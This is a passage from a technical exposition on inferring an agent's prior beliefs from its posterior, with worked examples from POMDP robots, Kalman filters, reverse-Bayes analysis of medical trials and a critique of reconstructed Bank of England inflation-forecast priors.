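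Reversal is easier if the earlier state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) studies this class, which includes the tiger problem as long as the agent only listens. If each earlier state leads to a different later one and could have produced the observation, the analyst can recover the prior by dividing each posterior probability by the probability of the observation from the matching earlier state, then rescaling. If two earlier states lead to the same later one, the posterior gives only a weighted sum of their prior probabilities. Fijalkow and colleagues also note that the number of states the agent considers possible never rises in this class, so an agent that now considers three states possible must have considered at least three before.

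The model also lets an observation depend on both the earlier and the later state, as when a sensor responds to movement. In that case, the action and the observation can't be undone separately. The analyst combines them in one table, which gives the probability of each later state together with the observation, given the earlier state, and looks for priors that the table maps to a multiple of the posterior.

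### A robot that may have been on the goal

The four-square robot example from Kaelbling and colleagues shows how these conditions interact. The squares form a row, and the third is the goal. When the robot tries to move east, it goes west one time in ten, and it stays where it is if a move would take it past either end of the row. Suppose the analyst knows only that the robot tried to move east, did not see the goal, and now has a belief of 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45 over the four squares, in order.

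The observation ruled out the goal square, so the posterior doesn't directly show how much predicted belief that square had, but we can calculate it from how the robot moves. Whatever the prior, the predicted belief in the first square is a tenth of the prior belief in squares one and two together, because the robot gets there only by failing to move east from one of them. The predicted belief in the fourth square is nine-tenths of the prior belief in squares three and four together. The whole prior adds up to one, so ten times the first square's predicted belief, plus the fourth square's divided by 0.9, must equal one.

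If the predicted belief for the goal was x, the predicted beliefs for the first and fourth squares were 0.10 × (1 − x) and 0.45 × (1 − x). Substituting these into the equation gives 1.5 × (1 − x) = 1, so x is one third. The predicted beliefs for the four squares were therefore 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3. In the three-door example, nothing moved, and the analyst had no such equation.

The prior is still not unique, because the four rows are dependent. Moving nine parts of probability from the fourth square to the third, and one part from the first to the second, leaves the predicted belief unchanged. The first move adds 0.9 parts to the predicted belief in square two and takes 0.9 from square three, and the second does the reverse. The robot's prior could have been one third in each of squares one, two and four, or it could have been 0.296, 0.370, 0.333 and 0 across the four squares, with a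 one-in-three chance that the robot was already on the goal. Both priors lead to the same posterior, as do all mixtures of the two.

If the analyst also knows that the robot had looked before it moved and had not seen the goal, the prior belief in the third square was zero. The only remaining possibility is a prior of one third in each ordinary square, which is the belief the robot started with.

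### A world that switches

Uniqueness doesn't make a prior easy to recover accurately. Consider a world with two states that switches from one to the other with probability q at each step. If b is the prior belief in one of them, the predicted belief in that state is

p = b(1 − q) + (1 − b)q

and solving for b gives

b = (p − q) ÷ (1 − 2q)

With q = 0.1, a predicted belief of 0.7 comes from a prior of (0.7 − 0.1) ÷ 0.8 = 0.75. The same formula applies to the noisy tiger game of Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi. In that game, the tiger has a one-in-five chance of being sent to a random side, so it has a one-in-ten chance of changing sides. For their predicted belief of 0.78, the formula gives a prior of 0.85.

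When q = 0.45, the next state depends only slightly on the current one. Priors of 0.70 and 0.80 give predicted beliefs of 0.52 and 0.53. Recovering the prior requires dividing by 1 − 2q = 0.1, which multiplies any error in the predicted belief by ten. At q = 0.1, the error would grow by only a quarter. At q = 0.5, the denominator is zero and every prior gives the same predicted belief, as happens when the tiger agent opens a door. Above 0.5, the prior becomes easier to recover again, and a state that switches nine times in ten is as easy to reverse as one that switches one time in ten because both are equally predictable.

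The observation step can magnify the error further. Suppose the agent lives in the world with q = 0.45 and hears a noise on the left, with the usual 85% accuracy. A posterior of 0.86 then implies a prior of about 0.70, and a posterior of 0.87 implies about 0.91. If a language model reported its confidence in whole percentages, the analyst couldn't get a usable estimate of its prior here, even if every report were honest and correctly rounded.

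### Reading an impossible answer

In the same world, where the state switches with probability 0.45, a predicted belief of 0.70 gives a "prior" of 0.25 ÷ 0.1 = 2.5 for one state and −1.5 for the other. No agent could have held that belief, because probabilities must lie between 0 and 1. Even an agent that was certain of its state should have a predicted belief of at most 0.55 after one step, and any agent's posterior after a left noise should be between 0.82 and 0.87. If an analyst reads a posterior of 0.93 and undoes the noise to get a predicted belief of 0.70, at least one of the assumptions is false.

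The analyst may have misread the posterior. The true figure could be no higher than about 0.87, so the reading would have to be off by nearly 0.06. That is less plausible if the analyst copied the number from a planner's memory than if they decoded it from neural activity, where errors of that size are ordinary.

The analyst may instead have the wrong model of the agent. An agent that thinks the world switches only one time in ten would reach 0.93 from a prior of 0.75. One that has the right switching rate but believes its hearing is 92% accurate would reach 0.93 from a prior of 0.86. If the hearing figure is right, the agent must assume a switching rate of at most 0.3 or at least 0.7, because no prior between 0 and 1 gives a predicted belief of 0.70 otherwise.

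Alternatively, the agent may not update by Bayes' rule. An agent with a prior of 0.70 also arrives at 0.93 if it corrects for the noise but ignores the possibility of a switch. The early version of Chattopadhayay and Halder's algorithm would have behaved this way because it left out the prediction step.

All these explanations fit the same posterior, but they imply different priors: 0.70, 0.75 and 0.86. The impossible answer shows that there is an error but doesn't identify it. A second reading of the same posterior would help expose a misreading, and an independent test of the agent's hearing would help check the model.

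A failure in this test means that the analyst's description of the agent is wrong, which can happen even when it describes the world correctly. Mattila, Rojas and colleagues (2020) make this distinction in *Inverse Filtering for Hidden Markov Models with Applications to Counter-Adversarial Autonomous Systems*. They consider an adversary that tracks a target using its own estimates of how the target moves and how accurate its sensor is. Their methods recover the estimates the adversary uses, even if these are poor. They also suggest looking for faults in a sealed sensor by comparing the values recovered from its output with the ones it is supposed to use. An impossible prior also signals a mismatch between the agent and its description, but more crudely.

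Recovering a possible prior is much weaker evidence about the model. When the tiger agent listens, every posterior has a prior, so the test can never fail, even if the analyst's figure for the agent's hearing accuracy is badly wrong. With q = 0.1, it fails only if the posterior after a left noise is below 0.39 or above 0.98. The test is sensitive when the action pulls all predicted beliefs close together, but small errors also distort the reconstructed prior most in those cases. An analyst can therefore rarely get both a strong check on the model and a precise prior from the same update.

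### Working from an uncertain posterior

With real measurements, a slightly negative prior may reflect only noise. Rodriques is willing to keep such results. He argues that applying the inverse to an estimated distribution gives a good prior even when the result isn't a proper probability distribution, because it converges to the true prior as the estimate improves. That may be reasonable within a longer calculation, but an analyst who wants to know what an agent believed has a reason to insist on a valid belief, because the agent can't have held a negative one.

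Constrained least squares searches only among valid priors. For each candidate, the analyst calculates the predicted belief it would produce and adds up the squared differences between that belief and the one obtained from the posterior. The estimate is the candidate with the smallest sum. Mattila and colleagues formulate a similar fit for the harder problem in which the model and the observations are also unknown. The search then has to consider every possible sequence of observations, and the error can have many local minima. When the model and observations are known, only the prior has to be estimated, and standard software can reliably find the best fit.

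The size of the remaining mismatch matters as much as the estimate. In the switching world with q = 0.45, a predicted belief of 0.70 gives a least-squares prior of exactly 1. An agent with that prior would have had a predicted belief of 0.55, and the gap of 0.15 shows that the model fits badly. A reader given only the estimate could conclude that the agent had been certain. When many priors fit equally well, least squares still returns only one, and which one may depend on the software.

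A linear programme, which finds the largest or smallest value of a quantity subject to linear constraints, avoids both problems. The analyst states how far the posterior could be from the measured value, say e in each state, and then asks for the smallest and largest prior probability of each state. The constraints are that the prior is valid and that, for every later state s′,

(b′(s′) − e) × Z ≤ O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ≤ (b′(s′) + e) × Z

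Here Z is the probability that this prior gives to the observation, which must be more than zero. The usual update divides by Z, which would make the constraints nonlinear. Multiplying both sides by Z keeps them linear, because Z is a weighted sum of the prior probabilities. Mattila and colleagues use the same rearrangement. It also works when the observation rules out a state, because it avoids dividing by zero.

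For the robot, the results are:

| Square | Prior range if the posterior is exact | Prior range if each figure may be off by 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 to 0.33 | 0.28 to 0.35 |
| Second | 0.33 to 0.37 | 0.31 to 0.39 |
| Third (goal) | 0 to 0.33 | 0 to 0.35 |
| Fourth | 0 to 0.33 | 0 to 0.35 |

The right-hand column assumes the robot's posterior has been rounded to two decimal places, except for the zero at the goal, which the observation guarantees. Most of the uncertainty about the third and fourth squares exists even without rounding, so a more precise posterior would barely reduce it. Knowing that the robot had not been on the goal would reduce it greatly, putting each of the other three probabilities within 0.03 of one third even with the rounding.

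Each range describes one state at a time, and some combinations of values within the ranges are not consistent priors. With an exact posterior, either the third or the fourth square can have a prior probability of 0.33, but not both, because their probabilities always sum to one third.

If no prior satisfies the constraints, the software reports that the problem is infeasible. The analyst can then raise e until a solution appears, to find the smallest measurement error that would explain the result. In the switching world, this is nearly 0.06, the gap between 0.93 and 0.87. The analyst should choose the original value of e from knowledge of the measurement, before seeing whether a prior exists. This is easy with some planners, such as the one in *Adaptive Belief Discretization for POMDP Planning* (Grover and Dimitrakakis, 2021). It replaces each belief it computes while looking ahead with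 the nearest point on a grid, and the grid is coarser for steps further in the future. An analyst who reads one of these beliefs can take e from the spacing of the grid.

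## Reversing updates about continuous quantities

Position, temperature and inflation vary continuously, so an agent's belief about one of them is a probability density, a curve whose area over any range gives the probability of that range. The analyst reverses the observation step as before, dividing the posterior by the likelihood at each value, and then rescales the curve so its total area is one. Ng (2010), in *Bayesian Inference Is a Two-way Street*, derives this formula and shows that a single observation is enough to recover the whole prior if every value the prior allowed could have produced that observation. He was working on missing-data problems, where statisticians had been approximating the answer by repeated simulation.

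With continuous quantities, the rescaling can fail because the area under the divided curve may be infinite, as can happen with normal distributions.

### Undoing a measurement

Suppose that the agent's belief and its measurement error both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, which is fully described by its mean and variance. The arithmetic is easiest with precision, which is one divided by the variance. A measurement adds its own precision to that of the belief, and the posterior mean is the average of the prior mean and the reading, weighted by their precisions. Rearranging these two rules gives

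prior precision = posterior precision − data precision

prior mean = (posterior precision × posterior mean − data precision × reading) ÷ prior precision

Suppose an agent has a posterior with mean 2 and variance 0.5, after a reading of 3 from a sensor whose error variance is 1. The posterior precision is 2 and the data precision is 1, so the prior precision is 1 and the prior variance is also 1. The prior mean is (2 × 2 − 1 × 3) ÷ 1 = 1. Running the update forwards confirms this, because the prior and the reading have equal precision, which puts the posterior mean halfway between 1 and 3, at 2.

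If the posterior variance were 1.2, its precision would be 0.83, and subtracting the data precision of 1 would give a prior precision of −0.17. No prior of any shape could lead to this posterior, because dividing the posterior by the likelihood gives a curve that rises without limit on both sides. In this model, an agent with no prior opinion would have a variance of 1 after the measurement, and any real prior information would reduce it. An agent with a variance of 1.2 must therefore assume a noisier sensor or depart from Bayes' rule, unless the analyst has misread its posterior.

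This check depends only on the variances. Any posterior mean has a corresponding prior mean, so the check can't detect a mistake about the reading. If the sensor showed 3 but the analyst thought it showed 5, the calculation would give a prior mean of −1.

The answer also becomes unstable as the posterior variance approaches the sensor's, because the prior then had little influence on the posterior. With a posterior variance of 0.9, and the same posterior mean and reading as before, the prior has a mean of −7 and a variance of 9. An error of 0.1 in the posterior mean would shift the inferred prior mean by 1.

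### Undoing the movement

In the example, the distribution with mean 1 and variance 1 is the predicted belief. If the state didn't move before the measurement, this is also the prior. If the state moved at random, the movement, called process noise, added its variance to the agent's uncertainty, so the analyst subtracts that variance to recover the prior. With a noise variance of 0.4, the prior has variance 0.6. Its mean is still 1 because the movement was equally likely to go either way.

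This subtraction can also give an impossible result. Even an agent that knew the state exactly before the movement would have a predicted variance of 0.4 after it and a posterior variance of 0.29 after the measurement. So a normal prior exists only if the posterior variance is at least 0.29 and less than 1. An agent with a smaller variance is more certain than its model allows, and one with a variance of 1 or more is less certain than it should be after the measurement.

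Often the state also drifts in a predictable way. If it shrinks to a fraction f of its value at each step before the noise is added, the analyst first subtracts the noise variance, then divides the remaining variance by f² and the mean by f. With f = 0.5, the prior in the example would have a mean of 2 and a variance of 2.4. As f approaches zero, the divisions magnify every error. At zero, the old state has no influence on the new one, so the agent's prior cannot be recovered, as is also the case when the tiger agent opens a door.

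These steps reverse one cycle of a Kalman filter. For a state with several components, such as position and speed, matrices replace the variances and precisions. The reconstructed variance must then be positive for every weighted combination of the components, so checking position and speed separately is not enough.

### Priors that someone would have to defend

Reverse-Bayes analysis uses the same algebra, but the analyst often starts from a posterior that nobody has reported. *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* gives the numbers for I. J. Good's 1950 example of extrasensory perception, in which a person correctly guesses n random digits from 0 to 9. The chance of guessing each digit by luck is one in ten. Good compared luck with a power that never fails, so n correct guesses have a likelihood ratio of 10ⁿ in favour of the power.

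Good then asked what prior odds would leave someone undecided. After 20 correct guesses, anyone whose prior odds on extrasensory perception were better than 1 in 10²⁰ should think it more likely than not. After three correct guesses, anyone whose prior odds were below 1 in 1,000 can still reject it. Good called this the device of imaginary results, because the experiment doesn't have to take place. A sceptic can imagine the result that would change their mind and work out from it how sceptical they must be now.

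These figures depend on how the rival hypothesis is defined. If the supposed power only raised the success rate from 10% to 20%, three correct guesses would have a likelihood ratio of 8 instead of 1,000. The calculation also leaves out cheating, which many people would consider more likely than luck or telepathy after 20 correct guesses.

Robert Matthews's analysis of credibility applies the idea to medical trials and other studies that report an estimate with a confidence interval. To challenge a statistically significant result, the analyst assumes a sceptic whose prior is normal and centred on no effect, then finds the prior variance at which the sceptic's 95% posterior interval just reaches zero. A sceptic with a narrower prior would remain unconvinced.

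The review applies this to the RECOVERY trial, which tested corticosteroids on hospital patients with Covid-19. In the data it uses, 95 of 324 treated patients died, compared with 283 of 683 in the comparison group. The estimated effect was −0.53 on the scale of log odds ratios, where zero means no effect and negative numbers mean fewer deaths. The 95% interval ran from −0.82 to −0.25. If L and U are the ends of that interval, the sceptic's prior interval runs from −S to S, where

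S = (U − L)² ÷ (4 × √(U × L)) = 0.57² ÷ (4 × √0.205) = 0.18

Updating this prior confirms the result. The prior has a standard deviation of about 0.09, compared with 0.145 for the trial's estimate, so it gets about 71% of the weight. The posterior mean is −0.15, and the posterior interval runs from −0.30 to almost exactly zero.

On the ordinary odds scale, an S of 0.18 means the sceptic must have been 95% sure beforehand that treatment would neither reduce the odds of death by more than about 16% nor raise them by more than 19%. The review also translates the prior into an imaginary earlier trial that found no effect, with 1,038 patients and 389 deaths in each group. To dismiss RECOVERY, a sceptic would need evidence equivalent to that trial, which is about twice RECOVERY's size.

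Matthews has a corresponding method for results that fall short of significance. REMAP-CAP, a smaller trial of the same treatment, estimated an effect of −0.34, with an interval from −0.96 to 0.29. An advocate could still call the benefit credible if outside evidence supported reductions in the odds of death between 0% and 85%. This range is wide because the trial was too small to rule out much.

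Some statisticians object that reverse-Bayes analysis allows cheating, since a researcher could choose a conclusion and then adopt whatever prior produces it. This objection is fair if the researcher never checks the prior, but Good and Matthews compare it with outside evidence. A prior equivalent to the data from an imaginary trial of 2,000 patients is also easier to criticise than a vague statement of doubt.

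The review also applies reversal to a real posterior, the pooled estimate from seven corticosteroid trials, which has a mean of −0.42 and a precision of 83.8. Subtracting the RECOVERY result leaves a mean of −0.26 and a precision of 36.1. Pooling the other six trials directly gives the same answer, apart from rounding. The reversal works because the pooled estimate was calculated by adding the trials' precisions.

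### The priors behind inflation forecasts

Ikefuji, Magnus and Yamagata (2024), in *Revealing priors from posteriors with an application to inflation forecasting*, apply the formulas for normal distributions to the Bank of England, whose Monetary Policy Committee sets interest rates to keep inflation near 2%, and the National Institute of Economic and Social Research, an independent forecaster. The posteriors are the probability distributions that both institutions publish as forecasts of British inflation.

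The study uses a mechanical forecast in place of a sensor reading. The forecast comes from a Phillips curve, a statistical relationship between inflation and unemployment. Ikefuji and colleagues estimate the curve from quarterly figures going back to 1971 and take the forecast's variance from its past errors. They assume that each institution starts with this forecast and uses Bayes' rule to combine it with its own views. The prior then accounts for any difference between the published forecast and the mechanical one. They also assume that all distributions are normal and that both institutions use the same mechanical forecast, so any difference between the published forecasts must come from the priors.

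The study examines three shocks: the Brexit referendum, the first Covid-19 lockdown and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. For each, it takes forecasts of the same future quarter made in the quarter of the shock and in the two quarters before. The results for the shock quarters are as follows, with means in per cent and standard deviations in brackets:

| | Referendum | Lockdown | Invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
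| Quarter being forecast | 2017, second quarter | 2021, first quarter | 2023, first quarter |
| Mechanical forecast | 1.47 (2.43) | 1.65 (2.35) | 7.61 (2.39) |
| Bank's published forecast | 1.99 (1.27) | 0.50 (1.84) | 9.31 (1.55) |
| Bank's reconstructed prior | 2.19 (1.49) | −1.31 (2.96) | 10.55 (2.04) |
| Institute's published forecast | 3.06 (1.40) | 0.95 (1.30) | 6.98 (1.53) |
| Institute's reconstructed prior | 3.86 (1.72) | 0.65 (1.56) | 6.54 (1.98) |
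| Actual inflation | 2.15 | 0.64 | 9.67 |

For the Bank's forecast after the invasion, the posterior precision is 1 ÷ 1.55² = 0.416 and the data precision is 1 ÷ 2.39² = 0.175. The prior precision is the difference, 0.241, which gives a prior standard deviation of 2.04. The prior mean is (0.416 × 9.31 − 0.175 × 7.61) ÷ 0.241, or about 10.5. The published forecast is a weighted average of the mechanical forecast and the prior mean, so the prior mean is always further from the mechanical forecast than the published forecast is.

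Ikefuji and colleagues use the two institutions' reports to explain the differences. After the referendum, the Institute expected a further cut in interest rates that the Bank didn't assume, which may explain its higher prior. During the lockdown, the Institute argued that the pandemic would reduce both supply and demand and so have little net effect on inflation. After the invasion, the Bank expected energy prices to stay near their peak for several months, while the Institute stressed that higher prices would reduce household incomes and lower inflation.

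The study also treats the width of each prior as a measure of confidence. Before the lockdown, the variance of the Bank's prior was less than half that of the mechanical forecast, but in the lockdown quarter it was 1.58 times as large. Ikefuji and colleagues conclude that the Bank had been very confident of meeting its inflation target and that the lockdown and the energy crisis undermined this confidence.

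### Did the forecasters hold these beliefs?

Good and Matthews calculate the priors a person would have to defend to reach a given conclusion, without claiming that anyone held them. Ikefuji and colleagues offer theirs as insight into what policy makers believed. That requires further evidence that the published forecast came from an update like the one they reverse, and that the mechanical forecast resembles the information the institution combined with its prior.

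The Bank of England's description of its own methods casts doubt on the update. *The Inflation Report projections* (Britton, Fisher and Whitley, 1998) explains how the Bank drew its fan charts, which show its forecast distribution as widening bands. Staff set the initial width from forecast errors over the previous ten years, and the committee then adjusted it if the future looked more or less uncertain than the past. The Bank's *Assessing the MPC's fan charts* also describes the centre, width and skew as three separate judgements.

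In the formulas, by contrast, the width determines how much weight the prior received. For the invasion quarter, the variances imply weights of 58% on the Bank's prior and 42% on the mechanical forecast, and the 10.55% figure follows from these weights. If the committee chose the width separately, nobody used those weights. The committee also entered the process earlier than the study assumes. Britton and colleagues describe a procedure in which members discussed the main assumptions and risks before seeing any forecast, and staff then built a draft from those discussions.

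The study's tables provide another test. To justify using the same type of distribution for priors and posteriors, Ikefuji and colleagues note that a forecaster would normally use one period's posterior as the next period's prior. Each group of three forecasts has the same target quarter, so there is no movement in the target to undo between forecasts. If the priors were beliefs carried over from the previous quarter, they should match that quarter's published forecasts.

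The reconstructed priors don't match the forecasts published a quarter earlier. The Bank's published forecast in late 2021 had a mean of 5.29%, but its reconstructed prior one quarter later had a mean of 10.55%. For the Institute, the corresponding means in the referendum quarter were 1.00% and 3.86%. Across the twelve comparisons possible from the tables, the means differ by about 1.5 percentage points on average.

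New information could explain these gaps. The prior, as the study defines it, includes everything the forecasters knew apart from the mechanical forecast, including news of the invasion, so it summarizes the other evidence at the same date. The gaps are consistent with that reading, but they rule out treating the 10.55% as what the Bank believed before the quarter's events.

The widths of the reconstructed priors are harder to explain as beliefs. In ten of the twelve comparisons, the prior is wider than the forecast published one quarter earlier. This happens even in quieter periods, when a shock is less likely to explain the added uncertainty. In the third quarter of 2019, the Bank's published forecast had a standard deviation of 1.37, while its reconstructed prior for the next quarter had a standard deviation of 1.62. The reversal always makes the prior wider than the current posterior,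 and the Bank kept the width of its published forecasts nearly constant at that time, so the extra width comes from the method and is not evidence that the Bank had become less certain.

The mechanical forecast may also not be independent of the prior. The formulas treat the two as separate sources of evidence, but the forecasters' other views were probably based partly on the same inflation and unemployment figures. Much of the data behind the mechanical forecast was also unchanged from the previous quarter. Treating this shared evidence as independent distorts both the mean and the width of the inferred prior.

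Neither institution relied on this Phillips curve alone. According to the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), statistical models supply the first two quarters of a forecast, a medium-sized economic model called COMPASS anchors the rest, and more specialised models and human judgement adjust the result. Ikefuji and colleagues acknowledge that their input is "highly stylized" and that the Institute has its own model, NiGEM. If the Bank's models had predicted 9.31% after the invasion, the reconstructed prior mean would also have been 9.31%, whatever the models' margin of error, as long as a prior existed. Some of the apparent difference between the two institutions' beliefs could therefore be a difference between their models.

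The inferred prior also depends on the assumed margin of error. The mechanical forecast's standard deviation of about 2.4 comes from a regression whose data include the high inflation of the 1970s. If a model fitted to calmer years gave the same forecast with a standard deviation of 1.8, the Bank's prior mean after the invasion would be about 14%. If the standard deviation were below 1.55, no prior would exist. Ikefuji and colleagues report that the published variances are smaller than the mechanical ones in every quarter they study, as the theory requires. This is weak support for the theory, because a forecaster whose recent errors were smaller than the regression's would pass the same test without updating by Bayes' rule.

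The lockdown result is especially fragile. The Bank published no distribution for inflation that quarter, so the study takes the 0.50% from an illustrative scenario for 2021 as a whole and borrows the standard deviation from the following quarter. Using the previous quarter's standard deviation of 1.34 instead would change the prior mean from −1.31% to −0.05%. Ikefuji and colleagues call the −1.31% hard to believe but take it as a sign of extreme uncertainty. A more cautious conclusion is that the Bank published too little information to reverse the update.

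Even a complete published forecast may not reflect what a committee expects. The Bank's forecasts assume that interest rates will follow the path financial markets expect. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, points out that committee members may disagree with this path, in which case the forecast may not fully reflect their outlook. The Institute made its own assumptions about interest rates, so the two published distributions can depend on different interest rate paths. Ikefuji and colleagues use such differences to explain the gaps between the priors, but forecasters don't necessarily believe the assumptions they adopt for a calculation.

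Some evidence supports the study. In the years it covers, the Bank described its forecasts as the committee's best collective judgement, and the committee reviewed them closely before publication. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) also finds that the Bank's inflation fan charts were fairly well calibrated, so the published widths were not arbitrary. But a well-calibrated distribution can come from a good record of past errors, and the paper criticises the charts for blurring those errors with judgement.

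The evidence does not support reading the reconstructed priors as the forecasters' beliefs. The most reliable part of the finding, already visible in the published figures, is that after the invasion the Bank forecast inflation 1.7 percentage points above the Phillips curve and the Institute forecast it 0.6 points below. Both institutions' reports contain plausible reasons for these departures. Converting the departures into priors of 10.55% and 6.54% adds precise numbers that depend on an update the forecasters probably didn't perform.

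## When many priors fit one posterior

An analyst may know what an agent believes now without knowing what evidence produced that belief. The Bank of England, for instance, publishes its inflation forecast but not everything the committee took into account. Without the evidence, more than one prior can fit the same posterior, even when the update is simple. The tiger agent's belief of 0.85 could come from a prior of 0.5 followed by a noise on the left, or a prior of 0.97 followed by a noise on the right.

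In that example the analyst knows that the agent heard one of two noises, and how accurate those noises are. If the agent could have learned from anything, such as a smell or a tip from a passer-by, far more priors are possible.

### When the evidence could have been anything

Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell worked out in 1982 which priors remain possible in that case, and *Superconditioning* (Huttegger, 2024) restates and extends their theorem. With a finite number of states, some evidence could have turned a prior into a given posterior exactly when the prior gave positive probability to every state that has positive probability under the posterior. The tiger agent's posterior gives both sides positive probability, so any prior strictly between 0 and 1 fits.

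The analyst can show this by constructing evidence that would move the agent from a given prior to the posterior. Under Bayes' rule, the probability of the evidence in each state must be proportional to the state's posterior probability divided by its prior probability. For a prior of 0.5, this gives 0.85 ÷ 0.5 = 1.7 for the left and 0.15 ÷ 0.5 = 0.3 for the right. A probability cannot exceed one, so the analyst divides both by 1.7, which gives 1 and 0.18. Evidence that always appears when the tiger is on the left, and 18% of the time when it is on the right, therefore takes the agent from 0.5 to 0.85. For a prior of 0.01, the two probabilities would be 1 and 0.0018. If a state's prior probability is zero, no evidence can raise it, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the evidence in that state, and the product is still zero.

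The same reasoning limits how probable the evidence can have been. Let e be the probability that the agent gave the evidence in advance. The agent's prior probability for a state covers the cases in which the evidence turns up and the cases in which it doesn't. The cases with the evidence account for e times the state's posterior probability, so for every state

prior probability ≥ e × posterior probability

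So e is at most the smallest ratio of prior to posterior. For a prior of 0.5, the ratios are 0.5 ÷ 0.85 = 0.59 and 0.5 ÷ 0.15 = 3.3, so the agent gave the evidence a probability of at most 0.59. For a prior of 0.97, they are 0.97 ÷ 0.85 = 1.14 and 0.03 ÷ 0.15 = 0.20, so the limit is 0.20. The invented evidence reaches these limits. The tiger's noises have slightly lower probabilities, 0.50 and 0.17, because when the tiger is on the left, the noise comes from the left only 85% of the time.

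An analyst who assumes that the evidence didn't astonish the agent can turn this limit into a range of priors. If the agent gave the evidence at least one chance in ten, its prior was at least 0.085 for the left and at least 0.015 for the right, so its prior for the left was between 0.085 and 0.985. If it gave the evidence at least an even chance, the range shrinks to between 0.425 and 0.925, which excludes the prior of 0.97. The analyst has to justify the assumed level of surprise from another source, since the posterior contains no information about it.

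Ranking the candidate priors by this limit would be a mistake, because it would always favour the agent that learned nothing. A prior of 0.85 has a limit of 1, since an agent that already believed 0.85 didn't need to learn anything.

The theorem does imply that if an agent updates by Bayes' rule and its posterior allows a state, its predicted belief allowed that state too. So if the tiger could not have moved, an agent that had ruled out the left-hand door and now thinks the tiger may be there must have changed its mind by some means other than Bayes' rule.

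Huttegger asks whether the condition is too permissive, since the evidence in the construction may be a mathematical artefact. He answers that genuine learning must meet the condition, but meeting it does not prove that any learning took place. If someone tampered with an agent's memory and moved its belief from 0.5 to 0.85, the change would still meet the condition. Finding a prior this way therefore shows only that the agent could have reached the posterior from it by learning.

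Still, the permissive assumption is sometimes right. Huttegger describes a model by Brian Skyrms in which an engineer can read an automaton's probabilities but not its machine language. The engineer sees the probabilities change but can't see why, although the machine may be applying Bayes' rule to something at the lower level. An analyst is in much the same position when they decode beliefs from a neural network with a probe and can't tell what in the input changed them.

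Knowing what else the agent might have come to believe narrows the possibilities again. Huttegger proves that if an agent could have ended with any of several posteriors, depending on what it learned, its prior must be their average, weighted by the probability of the evidence leading to each. An analyst who knows that the tiger agent could only have ended at 0.85 or 0.15 can infer that its prior was between those values, which rules out 0.97. An agent that started at 0.97 could have ended at 0.85 or 0.995, and the weighted average is 0.17 × 0.85 + 0.83 × 0.995 = 0.97.

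### Reporting the whole set

Several priors may fit the same posterior even when the action and the observation are fully known. Suppose a robot is in one of three rooms. Rooms one and two both open into a hall, and room three opens into a yard. The robot walks out with its camera switched off, and afterwards it is 0.6 sure that it is in the hall and 0.4 sure that it is in the yard. Its prior for room three must have been 0.4. Its priors for rooms one and two must have added up to 0.6, but that 0.6 could have been split between them in any way.

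The safest report gives all of these priors. It relies only on the model and the posterior, and it shows the reader which parts of the answer are settled. But it may not answer the analyst's original question. For example, a range of 0 to 0.6 for each room doesn't show whether the robot favoured room one over room two.

When the analyst knows the action and the observation, the consistent priors form a polytope, so any mixture of two of them is also consistent and a range has no gaps. That no longer holds when the analyst doesn't know the observation. In the tiger problem, only 0.5 and 0.97 fit. An agent that started halfway between them, at 0.735, would have moved to 0.94 or 0.33 after one noise. Reporting the two values is therefore accurate, while reporting a range from 0.5 to 0.97, or an average, would be wrong.

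### Choosing a single prior

An analyst sometimes needs a single prior, for example to simulate the robot from the moment before it moved. A common choice is the prior with the highest entropy among those consistent with the posterior. Entropy, −Σ b(s) log b(s), measures how evenly a belief b spreads probability over the states. In the three-room example, the highest-entropy prior is 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, because the posterior gives no reason to consider room one more likely than room two, or the reverse.

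The argument for this choice is that it attributes no more opinion to the agent than the posterior requires, but the agent may well have had more. Kaelbling and colleagues' four-square robot did, and its real prior is known. For its posterior of 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45, the highest-entropy prior is about 0.31, 0.35, 0.17 and 0.17. That prior gives a one-in-six chance that the robot had been on the goal, which the robot's real prior had ruled out.

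This error is systematic because moving a tiny amount of probability into a state that has none always raises the entropy. The method therefore assigns zero probability to a state only if every consistent prior does. An analyst studying a dogmatic agent will infer a prior that is more open-minded than the agent's actual one.

The answer also depends on how the analyst lists the states. If the two halves of room one count as separate states, three states lead into the hall and each gets 0.2. The robot's belief in room one rises from 0.3 to 0.4, although nothing about the robot has changed.

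The analyst can also start from a reference prior, a distribution over the earlier states that comes from another source, and pick the prior closest to it among those consistent with the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ b(s) log(b(s) ÷ r(s)), where b is the candidate prior and r is the reference prior. If the reference prior is uniform, this gives the highest-entropy prior again.

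Suppose the reference prior for the three rooms is 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. It already satisfies the constraints, so it is its own closest match, and the analyst reports that the robot favoured room one over room two by five to one. A reference of 0.25, 0.05 and 0.7 gives the same answer, because the posterior fixes the total for rooms one and two at 0.6 and the reference only supplies the ratio for dividing it. The reference has only this effect because the divergence is the sum of two parts. One part depends on how much probability goes to the hall side and the yard side, which the posterior fixes. The other depends on how rooms one and two share their total, and it is zero when they share it in the same ratio as the reference.

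The analyst must also choose a measure of closeness. Minimising the sum of squared differences from 0.25, 0.05 and 0.7 gives 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, which lowers the robot's odds for room one over room two from 5:1 to 2:1.

In the three-room example, there is a good argument for the Kullback–Leibler version, because it does what Bayes' rule would do for an analyst who got better information about the total probability of rooms one and two but no new information about how that total is split between them. But *Updating Probabilities* (2003) shows that when information fixes the probabilities of two overlapping events, Bayes' rule could not produce the closest distribution for almost all values of those probabilities, however the information arrived. The exceptions are mostly cases like the three rooms, in which the information reduces to totals for separate groups of states. The four-square robot's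 posterior does not reduce to such totals, so an analyst who picks the closest prior there needs a different justification.

When the evidence could have been anything, both methods fail. Any prior that rules nothing out is consistent with the posterior, so the highest-entropy prior is always an even spread, and the closest prior to a reference is the reference itself. The highest-entropy method would give the tiger agent a prior of 0.5 whether its posterior was 0.85 or 0.01.

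### Weighing the candidates

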